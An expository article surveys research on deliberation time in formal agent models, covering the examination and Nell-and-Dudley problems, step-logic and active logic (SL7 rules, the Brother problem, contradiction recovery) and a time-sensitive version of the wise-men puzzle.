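# Deliberation time as a limited resource in formal models of agents

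## The examination problem and the assumption that the world waits

Deliberation time is the time an agent spends working out what to do. Most formal models of reasoning and choice leave it out. They specify what follows from an agent's beliefs, or which of its options is best, and treat the agent as having the answer as soon as the question comes up. A smaller body of work, much of it from artificial intelligence research since the 1980s, includes deliberation time. The agents in these models may be people, robots or programs, and thinking takes time they could have used for something else.

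Perlis, Elgot-Drapkin and Miller (1991) describe the examination problem in *Stop the World—I Want to Think*. A student sits a timed exam and begins by deciding which part to work on first. A good choice can raise her mark, but deciding takes time away from answering, so planning that helped in the opening minutes starts to do harm if she keeps it up. Nirkhe, Kraus, Miller and Perlis return to the problem in *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then* (1997). In their version, the student may also try part of a question just to judge how hard it is, which makes planning harder to separate from working. In one particularly bad outcome that the paper describes, she solves a problem completely in her head and has no time left to write it down. The examiner sees a blank page, but under most theories of reasoning she did nothing wrong, because she reached the right answer.

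The Nell and Dudley problem has the same structure and higher stakes. Nell is tied to the railway tracks, and Dudley must plan and carry out a rescue before a train arrives. If he searches every possible plan for the best one, Nell dies while he searches. Nirkhe and colleagues make the problem harder by supposing that he has never rescued anyone and has no ready estimates of what is worth trying. They also state the time constraint exactly: if Dudley must reach his goal by time *d*, then at every moment his remaining planning and acting must together fit into *d* − Now, which shrinks as he thinks.

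*A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (McDermott, 1982) introduced the two characters with a different puzzle. Dudley is a problem-solving program that adopts a plan to save Nell and adds to its model of the world that the plan will be carried out. The model now implies that Nell is safe, so the program deletes the plan as unnecessary. That puts Nell back in danger, and the cycle can start again. This puzzle doesn't involve time pressure. When *The Little Nell Problem* (Thomason, 2016) retells the story, Dudley believes that he has enough time, and the difficulty lies wholly in how his beliefs and intentions depend on each other. The version with time pressure was in print by 1990, when Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, described it as a problem they had designed their logic for but had not yet solved.

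### Three timeless models

Perlis and colleagues use the term "stop-the-world" for the usual assumption that the world stands still while the agent reasons. A model built on this assumption is timeless, meaning that the agent reaches conclusions or makes choices without any time passing in its world. The assumption takes a different form in logic, decision theory and planning, and the exam student fails to fit each form for a slightly different reason.

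In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, this assumption is called logical omniscience. An agent that knows something also knows everything that follows from it, however long the chain of inference. If it believes *p* and believes that *p* implies *q*, then it believes *q*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to a 1962 book by the logician Jaakko Hintikka and points out that such an agent also knows every tautology. In *Memory, Reason, and Time*, Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis (1991) picture this way of studying reasoning as theorems dropping one by one into a "final tray of conclusions", with the logician looking only at the full tray. The logician can ask whether a formula is in the tray, but not whether it arrived within, say, fifty steps.

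Suppose the exam is in mathematics. What the student has learned, together with the question paper, implies the answers. A logically omniscient student therefore knows all the answers as soon as she has read the paper, and only her writing speed can limit her. She has no reason to plan which question to think about first, because she does not need to think about any of them.

Logicians had noticed that real agents are not like this, and several had proposed weaker logics before 1991. Kurt Konolige's agents could have incomplete rules of inference. In a system by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, an agent could believe *p* and that *p* implies *q*, yet not believe *q* because it was unaware of *q*. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues object that these agents believe less than an omniscient one but still form all their beliefs instantly. The weaker logics can describe a student in the exam who never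 learned integration, but not one who knows how to integrate and needs twelve minutes to do it. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) remark that standard epistemic logics still usually treat getting evidence as if it used no resources, although in many computer systems access to information takes time, memory or energy.

Decision theory has its own version. An agent that maximises expected utility gives each option *a* the value

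EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*),

which is the utility U of each possible outcome *s*, weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes *a*, and added up. It then takes the option with the highest value. The formula has no term for the work of listing the options, finding the numbers and comparing the sums. *Computational Limits*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses the term "perfect rationality" for an agent that reasons about the best action without regard to its limited computing resources.

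For the student, an option might be an order in which to answer the questions. Ten questions can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and working out the expected mark for one order every second would take her 42 days. A sensible student considers two or three orders and then starts. Her real decision is how many to consider, and the formula applies only after someone has chosen that number. Adding "think for another minute" to the list of options doesn't solve this, because working out the expected utility of thinking for another minute also takes time.

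Classical planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions, assumes more openly that the world stays still during deliberation. The planner gets an initial state, a goal and a list of available actions, each of which changes the state instantly. It returns a sequence that leads from the initial state to the goal, ignoring anything that happens during the search. Suppose our student has sixty minutes and decides to spend forty on part A and twenty on part B. If the decision took her ten minutes, she has only fifty left for a plan that needs sixty.

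Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call an environment static if it cannot change while the agent deliberates, and dynamic if it can. They call it semidynamic if it stays the same but the agent's score changes with time. Their example is chess with a clock, where the position stays fixed while the player's time runs down. The exam is also semidynamic, since its questions do not change during the hour. Dudley's world is fully dynamic, because the train keeps moving while he deliberates.

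### Reasoning about time and reasoning in time

Temporal logic is a large and old field, but logicians can still be accused of neglecting the time that reasoning takes. A temporal logic contains sentences about times, such as "the train passes the bridge before it reaches the station", and the reasoner draws conclusions from them in what Perlis and colleagues describe as a timeless present.

*Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time* (Ismail and Shapiro, 2000) defines the difference between reasoning *about* time and reasoning *in* time. An agent reasons about time if some of the sentences in its memory refer to times. This condition concerns only subject matter, since someone could reinterpret the same sentences as statements about points on a line or whole numbers, and the rules of inference would work as before. To reason in time, an agent must meet two further conditions. Its memory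 must always contain a term for the current time, and a different term must fill this role as time passes. Its reasoning must also take time, so that the term for "now" at the end of a piece of reasoning differs from the one at the start.

A teacher preparing exam advice a week ahead reasons about time by working out that part B takes twenty minutes, so students should start it by 9:40. A student taking the exam can use the same reasoning, but she also needs to know what time it is, and her belief about that becomes false within a minute unless she keeps updating it.

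Ismail and Shapiro give an example that shows why the word "now" matters in a rule for acting. Their artificial agent, Cassie, works in a factory and holds the rule that for any time *t*, when the fire alarm sounds at *t*, it should leave the building. Someone then tells Cassie that the alarm sounded at some time in the past. The report matches the rule, so Cassie leaves, although the building is not on fire. Replacing *t* with "now" does not help if "now" merely abbreviates the name of the current moment, since the rule would then apply only to the moment at which Cassie learned it. A rule for pure inference can safely cover all times, but because an agent can act only in the present, a rule for acting has to track the current time.

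Perlis and colleagues also require what they call reasoning in time about one's own reasoning in time. A student halfway through a problem may stop to judge how she is doing. This takes perhaps half a minute, which she has to count as spent, or she will base her next decision on time she no longer has. They argue for treating thought this way because reasoning is itself an action. They define an action, loosely by their own admission, as something that takes time and is at least partly under one's control, and reasoning meets both conditions. A plan can therefore include reasoning, as when a shopper plans to visit a store, compare prices there and then decide.

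### Late conclusions, spent time and outdated facts

When thinking takes time, three things change for the agent, and a model can include any one of them without the others.

Drawing conclusions takes time, so when the student has to act, she can use only the consequences she has drawn so far. This is mostly a handicap, but it makes one common kind of reasoning easier to describe. People often assume that a case is typical because they know nothing unusual about it. An omniscient agent would first have to settle everything it could ever come to know, which in general is an infinite and undecidable problem. Perlis and colleagues replace this with the weaker condition that the agent has not thought of anything unusual *so far*. The agent can check this by searching its finite store of past conclusions. A student who sees no catch in question 3 reasons this way when she treats it as routine,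 and she can change her mind if she finds a catch later.

Thinking also uses up limited time. The student has sixty minutes for both planning and writing, so each minute she plans leaves one less for writing, even if nothing else in the hall changes. She needs a model that shows how many marks a minute of planning is worth.

Finally, the agent's starting facts can go out of date. *Computational Limits* says that there may be little use in taking ten minutes to derive what was the best thing to do ten minutes ago. McDermott had complained in 1982 that programs confused this with ordinary error. A program that believes a car is drivable because there is petrol in the tank should drop the belief if it discovers that the tank was empty all along, which means the belief was mistaken, but also if the car has since burned the petrol, which means the belief was true and no longer is. For the exam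 student, the only fact that goes out of date is the time, as in Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's example of a reasoner who must replace "it is now 3pm" with "it is now 3:15pm" while the task is still unfinished. Dudley must also revise his belief about where the train is.

Thinking uses up a chess player's limited time, but the position on the board stays the same. Information can also go out of date when deliberation uses no scarce time. A forecaster who runs a program overnight on an otherwise idle computer loses no working time, but the evening's weather readings are hours old when the forecast comes out.

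### Whether faster machines would remove the problem

Perlis and colleagues raise the obvious objection to their own argument that slow thinking looks like an implementation issue for engineers. On this view, a theory of reasoning should specify what follows from what, and faster processors will make the delay too small to matter. Their three replies are not equally strong.

Their first reply is that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no procedure is guaranteed to finish with the right answer in every case. Speed does not help, because a computation that never ends on a slow machine never ends on a fast one either. This refutes the idea that an agent could come to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. But it does not apply to the exam timetable, a finite problem that a fast enough machine could solve.

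For finite problems, the argument depends on the next reply, that nobody should expect arbitrarily fast planning from any future processor or parallel design. Perlis and colleagues mention quantum limits on computing speed in a footnote but regard them as overkill. They ask instead who believes that a device the size of a mobile robot or a brain could compute arbitrarily fast. This is an appeal to plausibility, not a proof, but the arithmetic of the exam supports them. A machine that compared a thousand orders a second would need an hour for ten questions, the full length of the exam, and 41 years for fifteen. A cleverer method may avoid most of those comparisons, but finding it, or at least recognising that it applies, also takes deliberation.

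The remaining reply is that people take time into account as they reason. For example, a shopper who needs something very soon plans to compare only a few prices before choosing. A theory of human thought has to cover this, however fast computers become, but this alone does not show that a designer of machines needs such a theory.

Part of the objection is right. When thinking takes a tiny share of the available time, a timeless model is a good approximation, and Nirkhe and colleagues grant that planning how to plan may take very little time in familiar situations. A student who has practised on twenty past papers already knows where she will begin. Their case depends on novel situations, in which the agent has to work out what its options are worth while time is passing.

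The objection also raises a theoretical worry, that a logic which accounts for the time reasoning takes will stop being a logic and become a description of a particular machine. Perlis and colleagues call this concern legitimate and say they had shared it. They did not see at first how a formal system could handle conclusions that change during reasoning, such as what time it is. They responded by building step-logic, a formal system in which each round of inference takes one tick of a clock that the reasoner can read.

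## Step-logic: a reasoner with a clock among its beliefs

In step-logic, a step is one tick of the reasoner's clock. Drapkin and Perlis proposed the system in *Step-Logics* (1986) because existing logics did not distinguish what an agent can prove from what it has proved so far. In one of their examples, two agents must find out whether a statement is true. Each works out that the other can prove it, assumes the other already has, and stops working, so neither proves it. A timeless model cannot describe this mistake, because its agents already believe everything they can prove.

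Drapkin and Perlis listed eight step-logics, SL0 to SL7, which differ in whether the agent can refer to its own beliefs, refer to the time, and withdraw beliefs. An SL0 agent can do none of these, and an SL7 agent can do all three. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis studied these two in detail. The SL0 agent derives only tautologies, sentences that are true by their form alone, but its beliefs multiplied so fast that the program bogged down an IBM PC-AT at a very early step.

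### Beliefs at a numbered step

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis define an agent by a formal language and two functions. The observation function, OBS, gives the finite set of sentences that reach the agent from outside at each step. The designer also uses it to supply axioms as observations. A history lists, for each step up to a given point, the beliefs the agent held and the observations that came in next. The inference function, INF, takes a history and returns the finite set of sentences the agent believes at the following step.

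The agent starts with no beliefs, so Thm(0), its set of beliefs at step 0, is empty. At every later step,

Thm(*i*) = INF(⟨Thm(0), OBS(1)⟩, ⟨Thm(1), OBS(2)⟩, …, ⟨Thm(*i* − 1), OBS(*i*)⟩).

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call the members of Thm(*i*) *i*-theorems. An *i*-theorem is something the agent believes at step *i*, and it may be false.

Suppose the exam student believes from step 1 that if question 3 needs integration, she should leave it until last. At step 4 she reads the question and sees that it does. Her beliefs now imply that she should leave it until last, but under the rules of SL7 she does not reach that conclusion until step 5.

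The timeless picture of a "final tray" would contain her two premises and her conclusion but no record of the delay. Nothing would ever leave the tray, because a sentence proved in an ordinary logic stays proved. A step-logic agent can lose beliefs as well as gain them, and it generally never reaches a final set. Some of its conclusions would not make sense in a final tray. In *Active Logics*, Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues give the example of someone who notices that they have worked on a chore for fifteen minutes without finishing it, and wonders whether to give up. That person can reasonably conclude this only if they have just spent fifteen minutes on the chore.

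Each agent's logic is paired with a meta-theory, in which an outside observer proves things about the agent. For any sentence α, the observer can prove K(*i*, α) exactly when the agent believes α at step *i*. Because the two are separate, the agent can contradict itself, as fallible reasoners do, while the theory about the agent stays consistent. Drapkin and Perlis also wanted the meta-theory to be "analytically complete", meaning that for every step and every sentence, the observer can prove either that the agent believes the sentence at that step or that it does not. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis report a proof of this for SL0.

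### The seven rules of SL7

SL7 uses ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then" and ∀*x* for "for every *x*". Three other expressions let the agent describe its own situation. Now(*i*) means that the current step is *i*. K(*i*, α), which here belongs to the agent's own language, means that the agent knew or believed α at step *i*. Contra(*i*, α, ¬α) means that it believed both α and ¬α at step *i*.

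| Rule | Situation at step *i* | Belief at step *i* + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock reading | any | Now(*i* + 1) |
| Observation | any | α, if α is in OBS(*i* + 1) |
| Modus ponens | the agent believes α and α → β | β |
| Extended modus ponens | the agent believes P₁*a*, …, Pₙ*a* and (∀*x*)[(P₁*x* ∧ … ∧ Pₙ*x*) → Q*x*] | Q*a* |
| Negative introspection | the agent does not believe α, but α occurs inside one of its beliefs | ¬K(*i*, α) |
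| Contradiction | the agent believes α and ¬α | Contra(*i*, α, ¬α) |
| Inheritance | the agent believes α | α, unless α has the form Now(*j*) or the agent has at step *i* a record that α was part of a contradiction at step *i* − 1 |

At each step, the agent applies every rule wherever it fits, using only its beliefs from the step before. A conclusion that needs three applications of modus ponens in a row therefore takes three steps. The extended version of modus ponens applies a general statement to a particular case. For example, if the student believes that any long question worth few marks can wait, and that question 7 is long and worth few marks, she infers that question 7 can wait.

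A belief survives from one step to the next only if the inheritance rule copies it or another rule produces it again. The inheritance rule never copies Now(*i*), because Now(*i*) is true only at step *i*. If the rule did copy it, the student would believe at step 41 that the time was both step 40 and step 41. Instead, the clock rule gives her Now(41), and she no longer believes Now(40). The agent therefore loses at least one belief at every step, even if it learns nothing new about the world.

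The changing clock belief can also trigger a conclusion at a particular time. Suppose each step lasts one second and the student believes Now(2400) → "start part B". Forty minutes into the exam, she believes Now(2400), and one step later she concludes that she should start part B. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues use the same device for an agent that eats lunch at noon.

Most of the agent's beliefs have no step number. The designers considered dating all of them, but the agent would then have needed a more complicated way to carry an undated truth forward. They did date its clock readings, its records of contradictions and its reports of what it did not know. The date keeps a report like ¬K(5, α) true even if the agent learns α at step 8.

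### Why the agent's self-knowledge lags by a step

Negative introspection gives the agent ¬K(*i*, α) at step *i* + 1, so the agent can know only at the next step that it lacked a belief. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis argue that this delay is unavoidable. Suppose the agent checks its step-5 beliefs, fails to find α, and adds ¬K(5, α) to them. The set now contains a sentence that was missing when the agent checked it. There are also infinitely many sentences the agent does not believe, so adding a report about each would make the set infinite, and a real agent can hold only finitely many beliefs.

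The agent also reports only on sentences that already occur inside its beliefs, because the delay alone does not keep the set finite. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis treat these as the sentences the agent is aware of. They explain, "You can't know you don't know something, if you never heard of it."

### The Brother problem

In Robert Moore's Brother problem, someone reasons, "If I had a brother, I would know it. I don't know that I have one, so I don't." An SL7 agent finds out what it does not know by searching the finite list of what it believed one step earlier.

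Let B mean that the agent has a brother, and let P be some fact that implies it, such as that the agent's parents have two sons. The agent starts with P → B and with the following default, a conclusion to draw in the absence of contrary evidence:

(∀*x*)[(Now(*x*) ∧ ¬K(*x* − 1, B)) → ¬B].

In words, if the agent did not know a moment ago that it had a brother, then it has none. The table starts at step 5, when the agent receives these sentences, and shows the new beliefs that matter for the puzzle. In the right-hand column, the agent also learns P at step 5.

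| Step | Without evidence of a brother | With P |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | P → B, the default | P → B, the default, P |
| 6 | ¬K(5, B) | B, ¬K(5, B) |
| 7 | ¬B | ¬B |
| 8 | – | Contra(7, B, ¬B) |
| 9 | – | B derived again, Contra(8, B, ¬B); ¬B gone |

If the agent has no evidence for B, it finds at step 6 that it did not believe B at step 5. It combines this with Now(6) and the default, and concludes at step 7 that it has no brother. If B itself had been among its beliefs at step 5, it would not have derived ¬K(5, B) and so would not have applied the default.

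The right-hand column is harder, because at step 5 the agent has evidence for a brother but has not yet used it. At step 6 it concludes B and also notes, correctly, that it did not believe B at step 5. From this note, ¬K(5, B), the default produces ¬B at step 7, which contradicts B. The agent records the contradiction at step 8, and the inheritance rule then copies neither B nor ¬B to step 9. But the agent still believes P and P → B, so modus ponens produces B again. The agent cannot derive ¬B again, because that would require ¬K(7, B), and it did believe B at step 7. The note ¬K(5, B) is still true but too old to activate the default.

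The same thing happens if P arrives late, say at step 10, after the agent has settled on ¬B. It derives B at step 11, records the clash at step 12, and from step 13 on believes only B.

However, the rules give a much worse result if the late evidence is B itself. Suppose a relative tells the agent at step 10 that it has a brother, and never mentions it again. B clashes with ¬B at once, and by step 12 the agent has dropped both. It has no other belief from which to derive B. At step 13 it notes that it did not believe B at step 12, and at step 14 it concludes again that it has no brother. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues admit that their own example works out "somewhat fortuitously". It works because the agent can derive B again from beliefs that survive the clash. An agent that kept observing B would also keep believing it. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis mention in a footnote that people know about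 their brothers from repeated experience over long periods, which the paper's treatment leaves out.

### How a contradiction stays contained

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. P implies "P or Q" for any Q, and "P or Q" together with ¬P implies Q. A logically omniscient agent with one contradiction among its beliefs therefore believes everything. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this the swamping problem.

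SL7 contains neither of the inferences used in that argument. But an agent that held the tautology P → (¬P → Q) could reach the same result with modus ponens alone. Starting with P and ¬P at step 10, it would infer ¬P → Q at step 11 and Q at step 12, just before the inheritance rule could remove P and ¬P. The designers generally do not give SL7 agents tautologies. Even an agent that had some could draw only finitely many stray conclusions at each step, which leaves time to intervene. The designers also suggested that an agent might stop using both halves of a contradiction as premises, which would have prevented it from inferring Q.

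The agent notices only direct contradictions, between a sentence and its negation. It can believe ¬α, ¬β and "α or β" indefinitely if nothing leads it to combine them. It also does not always need to resolve a contradiction it has noticed. If Dudley finds one while the train is approaching, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis think it may be best for him to set it aside and continue the rescue.

SL7 deals poorly with the beliefs connected to a contradiction. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues describe an agent that infers Q from P and later observes ¬P. It drops P and ¬P but goes on believing Q, although its only reason for Q was P. Another agent believes Q, Q → R and Q → ¬R. It derives R and ¬R, drops them, and then derives both again, because it still believes the three sentences that led to them.

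Their repair is to store each belief together with the beliefs used to derive it. When the agent finds a contradiction, it marks as distrusted the two contradictory sentences, the beliefs that led to them, and any belief whose every derivation includes a distrusted sentence. It stops inheriting these and stops using them in modus ponens. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues state a recovery theorem for this system: if observations stop after some step, and none of them contains the special term for distrust, the agent eventually has no distrusted beliefs and no direct contradictions. The agent may lose much of what it believed in the process. For example, an agent that has been told only P and ¬P ends up believing neither. Storing derivations also takes more resources as chains of reasoning lengthen, and the designers rely on everyday reasoning consisting of short chains with frequent observations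 in between.

The recovery theorem, which covers only direct contradictions, goes some way towards a more general conjecture that Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis made in 1990. They call an agent self-stabilizing if it returns to consistency, and stays there, after any finite set of observations, however contradictory. They conjectured that a natural and powerful class of such agents exists, and regarded this as an "acid test" of their approach.

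### What the theorems establish

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis use a sequence of interpretations M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, one for each step, to say when an agent's beliefs are true. An interpretation determines which sentences are true. Now(*i*) must be true in Mᵢ. The sequence is a step-model of the agent if every Mᵢ also makes all the agent's step-*i* beliefs true and gives a correct record of what the agent believed at each step.

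The soundness theorem is that whatever the agent believes at step *i* is true in Mᵢ, for every step-model. This follows almost immediately from the definition, which already requires the step-*i* beliefs to be true. A step-model reflects the agent's beliefs and may not match the outside world. More usefully, an agent with a step-model has a consistent set of beliefs at every step, since no interpretation can make an inconsistent set true.

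Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis prove that an SL7 agent has a step-model if all its observations are logically valid (true under every interpretation) and none contains Now. They build a sequence of interpretations and check each of the seven rules, step by step. The ban on Now matters because a sentence without it keeps the same truth value throughout this sequence, so the agent can safely carry it forward.

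These conditions rule out almost every interesting use of SL7. The agent in the Brother problem breaks both because its default contains Now and is not logically valid. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis therefore treat the brother examples separately, showing that the agent stays consistent when it has no evidence of a brother or believes B from the start. When it starts with P, it is inconsistent from step 6 to step 8 in the table and consistent afterwards. At step 6 it does not yet believe ¬B, but its beliefs are already inconsistent because it believes B, while the default, Now(6) and ¬K(5, B) together imply ¬B.

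At the other extreme, an SL7 agent that never observes anything has only one belief at step *i*, Now(*i*). It has no premises for modus ponens and nothing it could conclude it doesn't know.

### Keeping time without falling behind

If the agent has to infer what time it is, that inference must also take time. Tracking this extra time would seem to need another inference, and so on without end. Perlis and colleagues reply that the clock belief changes in parallel with the rest of the agent's reasoning. While the agent infers β from α and α → β between steps 10 and 11, the clock rule produces Now(11), so the agent has both beliefs at step 11. They suggest that a physical clock inside the agent could record the time. Timekeeping then takes no additional steps, so the regress does not start.

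This reply works because every step takes the same amount of time, no matter how much the agent infers. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed equal inference times for simplicity. *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind*, an overview of the Maryland research programme, suggests thinking of a step as perhaps a tenth of a second, about the time people need for an elementary cognitive task. But an SL7 agent applies every rule wherever it fits, so a machine running it would have to complete all those inferences in a tenth of a second, however many there were. If it fell behind, Now(*i*) would no longer match the actual time.

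The number of inferences can easily become unmanageable, since introspection alone produces a great many. When the agent notes ¬K(5, B), that note contains the sentence K(5, B), which the agent does not believe either, so at the next step it can note ¬K(6, K(5, B)). Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues concede that with introspection the belief set stays finite but may grow exponentially. Later versions of the logic limit the agent's working memory.

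Brody and Perlis go further in *Diasynchronic Logic*, where the agent thinks only one thought at a time. A control process chooses among the potential inferences, which an SL7 agent would draw all at once. This process, itself written in active logic, builds each thought over several steps and can change it along the way. An agent counting the people entering a room might begin to think that there are eight, correct this to nine and then ten, notice that counting is taking too long, and settle for "at least ten". This avoids the flood of inferences, but Brody and Perlis warn that a poor control process could make the logic lose desirable properties such as completeness, because the agent might never draw some of its potential conclusions.

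### Times that outlive their moment

An agent can keep outdated beliefs about the time even if the inheritance rule excludes Now(*i*). Suppose the agent believes the tautology Now(10) → Now(10). At step 10 it also believes Now(10), so modus ponens gives it Now(10) at step 11, alongside the correct Now(11). It still believes the tautology at step 11, so it derives Now(10) again at step 12 and at every later step. Perlis and colleagues call this a dangling time parameter, because the number 10 no longer matches the actual time.

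The Brother problem has a less obvious case. The default could just as well have been

(∀*x*)[Now(*x*) → (¬K(*x* − 1, B) → ¬B)].

In classical logic this is equivalent to the original version, but in SL7 it causes a problem. From Now(6), the agent infers at step 7 that ¬K(5, B) → ¬B. This sentence does not mention Now, so the inheritance rule carries it forward indefinitely. It also remains true that the agent did not know B at step 5, so from step 8 onwards the agent keeps inferring that it has no brother, whatever evidence it has since acquired. The original default avoids this by requiring Now(*x*) and ¬K(*x* − 1, B) together, so the agent has to use both while they are current.

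One safer option is to turn the default into an inference rule that lets the agent infer ¬B directly from Now(*i*) and ¬K(*i* − 1, B). Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis preferred to keep it as a sentence, because an agent can reason about its own sentences. Perlis and colleagues wrote in 1991 that they knew of makeshift fixes but had not found an elegant one that avoided severely limiting the logic. So designers cannot freely replace one sentence with a logically equivalent one.

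### Later semantics and implementations

Step-models do not describe an agent when its beliefs are inconsistent, although step-logic was partly meant for such moments. Researchers extended the system into what they now call active logic and tried several other semantics. In *Thinking takes time* (1995), Nirkhe, Kraus and Perlis gave a sound and complete characterization of a version that adds belief operators. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues say that their own modal semantics came closer to representing belief that develops in real time, but that its agents still held many beliefs before they could have reached them.

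Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, start from the idea that an inconsistent set of beliefs seems consistent until someone notices the problem. Fred believes that John is from the Midwest, that if John is from the Midwest he is unhappy, and that John is happy, but he has never put the three together. Anderson and colleagues represent Fred's view with an apperception function, which assigns a number to each occurrence of a basic sentence. Occurrences with different numbers count as different sentences, so if "John is happy" has the number 0 in one belief and 1 in another, the beliefs no longer clash. At least one such function always makes the beliefs consistent, because when every occurrence has its own number, no two can conflict.

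They then define what the agent may conclude about the world in one step. A sentence qualifies if some consistent renumbering of the beliefs, with direct contradictions removed, classically implies it. Clock reading, introspection, inheritance and a restricted modus ponens are all sound under this definition. The rule that a contradiction implies everything is unsound, because no consistent set of sentences implies, for example, the negation of a tautology. The definition also allows an agent to go from Now(*t*) at one step to ¬Now(*t*) at the next, which would be absurd as a rule in ordinary logic.

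An earlier version, from Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues' *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, differed only in resetting all the numbers to zero after each step. Johan Hovold showed that this reset made it fail. An agent that believes *p*, *p* → *q* and ¬*q* can renumber *p* to make these consistent, then infer *q* → *r* from ¬*q*, for any sentence *r*. After the reset, it can renumber ¬*q* instead and infer *r* from *p*, *p* → *q* and *q* → *r*, so it can come to believe anything in two steps. The 2008 version keeps the numbers, but this makes the agent weaker, because two occurrences of a sentence with different numbers no longer combine in an inference. For practical agents, Anderson and colleagues suggest going back to the reset and leaving out the rule that leads from ¬*q* to *q* → *r*. They leave open which set of rules would give an agent the most power without this danger.

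Their semantics covers one agent, a language that is essentially propositional (without statements about every *x*), and a world that never changes. The last restriction is serious for a logic meant for agents like Dudley, because the semantics cannot describe the train getting closer as his clock advances. Anderson and colleagues expected the basic extension to a changing world to be straightforward, but thought reasoning about facts tied to particular times would be harder.

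Programmers have also implemented the theory, starting with Prolog versions of SL0 and SL7. *Alma/Carne* (Purang, 2001) describes a general-purpose implementation of active logic and uses it to build a reasoner that withdraws conclusions when new information undermines them. The reasoner succeeded on many examples from the literature. *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications* (Goldberg and Perlis, 2022) returns to default reasoning and also treats an agent's changing beliefs about itself and others. *Time-Situated Metacognitive Agency* describes a new reasoner in which beliefs can contain quoted beliefs. This lets its agent work out what another agent, which also needs time to think, has concluded.

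## Describing how far a slow reasoner has got

Sometimes an agent needs to know how far someone else has got in their thinking. Logicians have studied this through the wise-men puzzle. In the version Drapkin and Perlis give in *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics*, a king seats three advisers one behind the other, so that each sees only the men in front of him. The king has three white cards and two black ones. He throws two away unseen and puts one of the others behind each chair. The advisers have thirty minutes to work out the colour of their own cards. After 29 minutes of silence, the man in front, who can see no cards, announces that his is white.

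The man at the front reasons that if the man at the back had seen two black cards, he would have known his own was white and said so. He didn't speak, so at least one of the two cards in front of him is white. The man in the middle could work this out too, and would have spoken if he had seen a black card in front of him. He also stayed silent, so the front card is white.

This works only if the other two have had time to think. *Another Formalization of the Wise Man Puzzle* (1975), a note by John McCarthy, sets aside a similar version because the wisest man "has to make assumptions about how fast his colleagues think". In McCarthy's replacement, the king asks all three men at once whether they know their colours, and repeats the question twice. The first two times, they all say they don't know, and the third time they all answer "white". The rounds of questions replace a clock, as long as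 everyone finishes thinking before the next round.

### Two wise men in nine steps

Perlis and colleagues bring time back into the puzzle, using a simplified version with two men. W2 sits behind W1 and can see W1's card, but W1 can see neither card. Both know that at least one card is white. W1 also believes that W2 will announce the colour of his own card one step after working it out, and that W1 will know of the announcement one step later.

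Suppose W1's card were black. W2 would know this at step 1, infer at step 2 that his own card was white, and say so at step 3. W1 would know of the announcement at step 4. The table shows how W1 reasons when he hears nothing.

| Step | W1's reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 | If my card is black, W2 knows it now. |
| 2 | If W2 knew at step 1 that my card was black, he has now worked out that his is white. |
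| 3 | I know of no announcement. |
| 4 | I still know of no announcement. |
| 5 | W2 made no announcement at step 3. |
| 6 | So W2 did not know his colour at step 2. |
| 7 | So W2 did not know at step 1 that my card was black. |
| 8 | So my card is not black. |
| 9 | My card is white. |

W1 needs the extra step between steps 3 and 4, although nothing seems to happen then. Without it, he would start from the silence at step 3 and conclude at step 4 that W2 made no announcement at step 2. At step 5 he would conclude that W2 did not know his own colour at step 1, and at step 6 that W2 did not know at step 0 that W1's card was black. This is true but useless, because the king had not yet set up the cards at step 0. W1 would have heard nothing by step 3 whichever card he had.

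The exact timing can vary. Perlis and colleagues note, for example, that W1 could hear an announcement in the same step as W2 makes it. But W1 must be right about how fast W2 thinks. Suppose W1's card is black and W2 needs ten steps to infer that his own is white. W2 will not speak until step 12, but by step 9 W1 has wrongly concluded that his own card is white. Drapkin and Perlis's two agents make the same kind of mistake when each stops working because it assumes the other has already found the proof.

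Konolige in 1984, and Kraus and Lehmann in 1987, formalized the puzzle with agents who draw all their inferences instantly. If W1's card were black, such a W2 would see it and immediately know his own colour, so W1 could draw his conclusion from any silence, however short. This gives the right answer, but W1 never has to judge whether W2 has had enough time to reason. Elgot-Drapkin (1991) applies step-logic to the three-man version in *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem*, and also objects that earlier formalizations ignored the role of time.

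### Proving that an agent has not reached a conclusion

W1's argument relies on what W2 did not know at particular times. McCarthy had found it much harder to prove that someone doesn't know something than that they do. In an earlier formalism, he could prove that the wise men knew their colours at the third question, but not that they didn't know them at the first two.

Drapkin and Perlis proved that the step-logic meta-theory for SL0 is analytically complete, meaning that an outside observer can use it to prove both kinds of fact. This completeness depends on how the agent gets its beliefs.

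At each step the designer gives the SL0 agent more logical axioms, beginning with the shortest, and the agent's only rule of inference is modus ponens. The observer's main principle is that the agent believes α at step *i* if and only if either α is an axiom short enough for the agent to have received by step *i*, or the agent believed some β and β → α at earlier steps. With the "only if", the observer can prove that the agent lacks a belief. At any step the agent has received finitely many axioms and drawn finitely many conclusions, so the observer can list all its beliefs and check that α is not among them.

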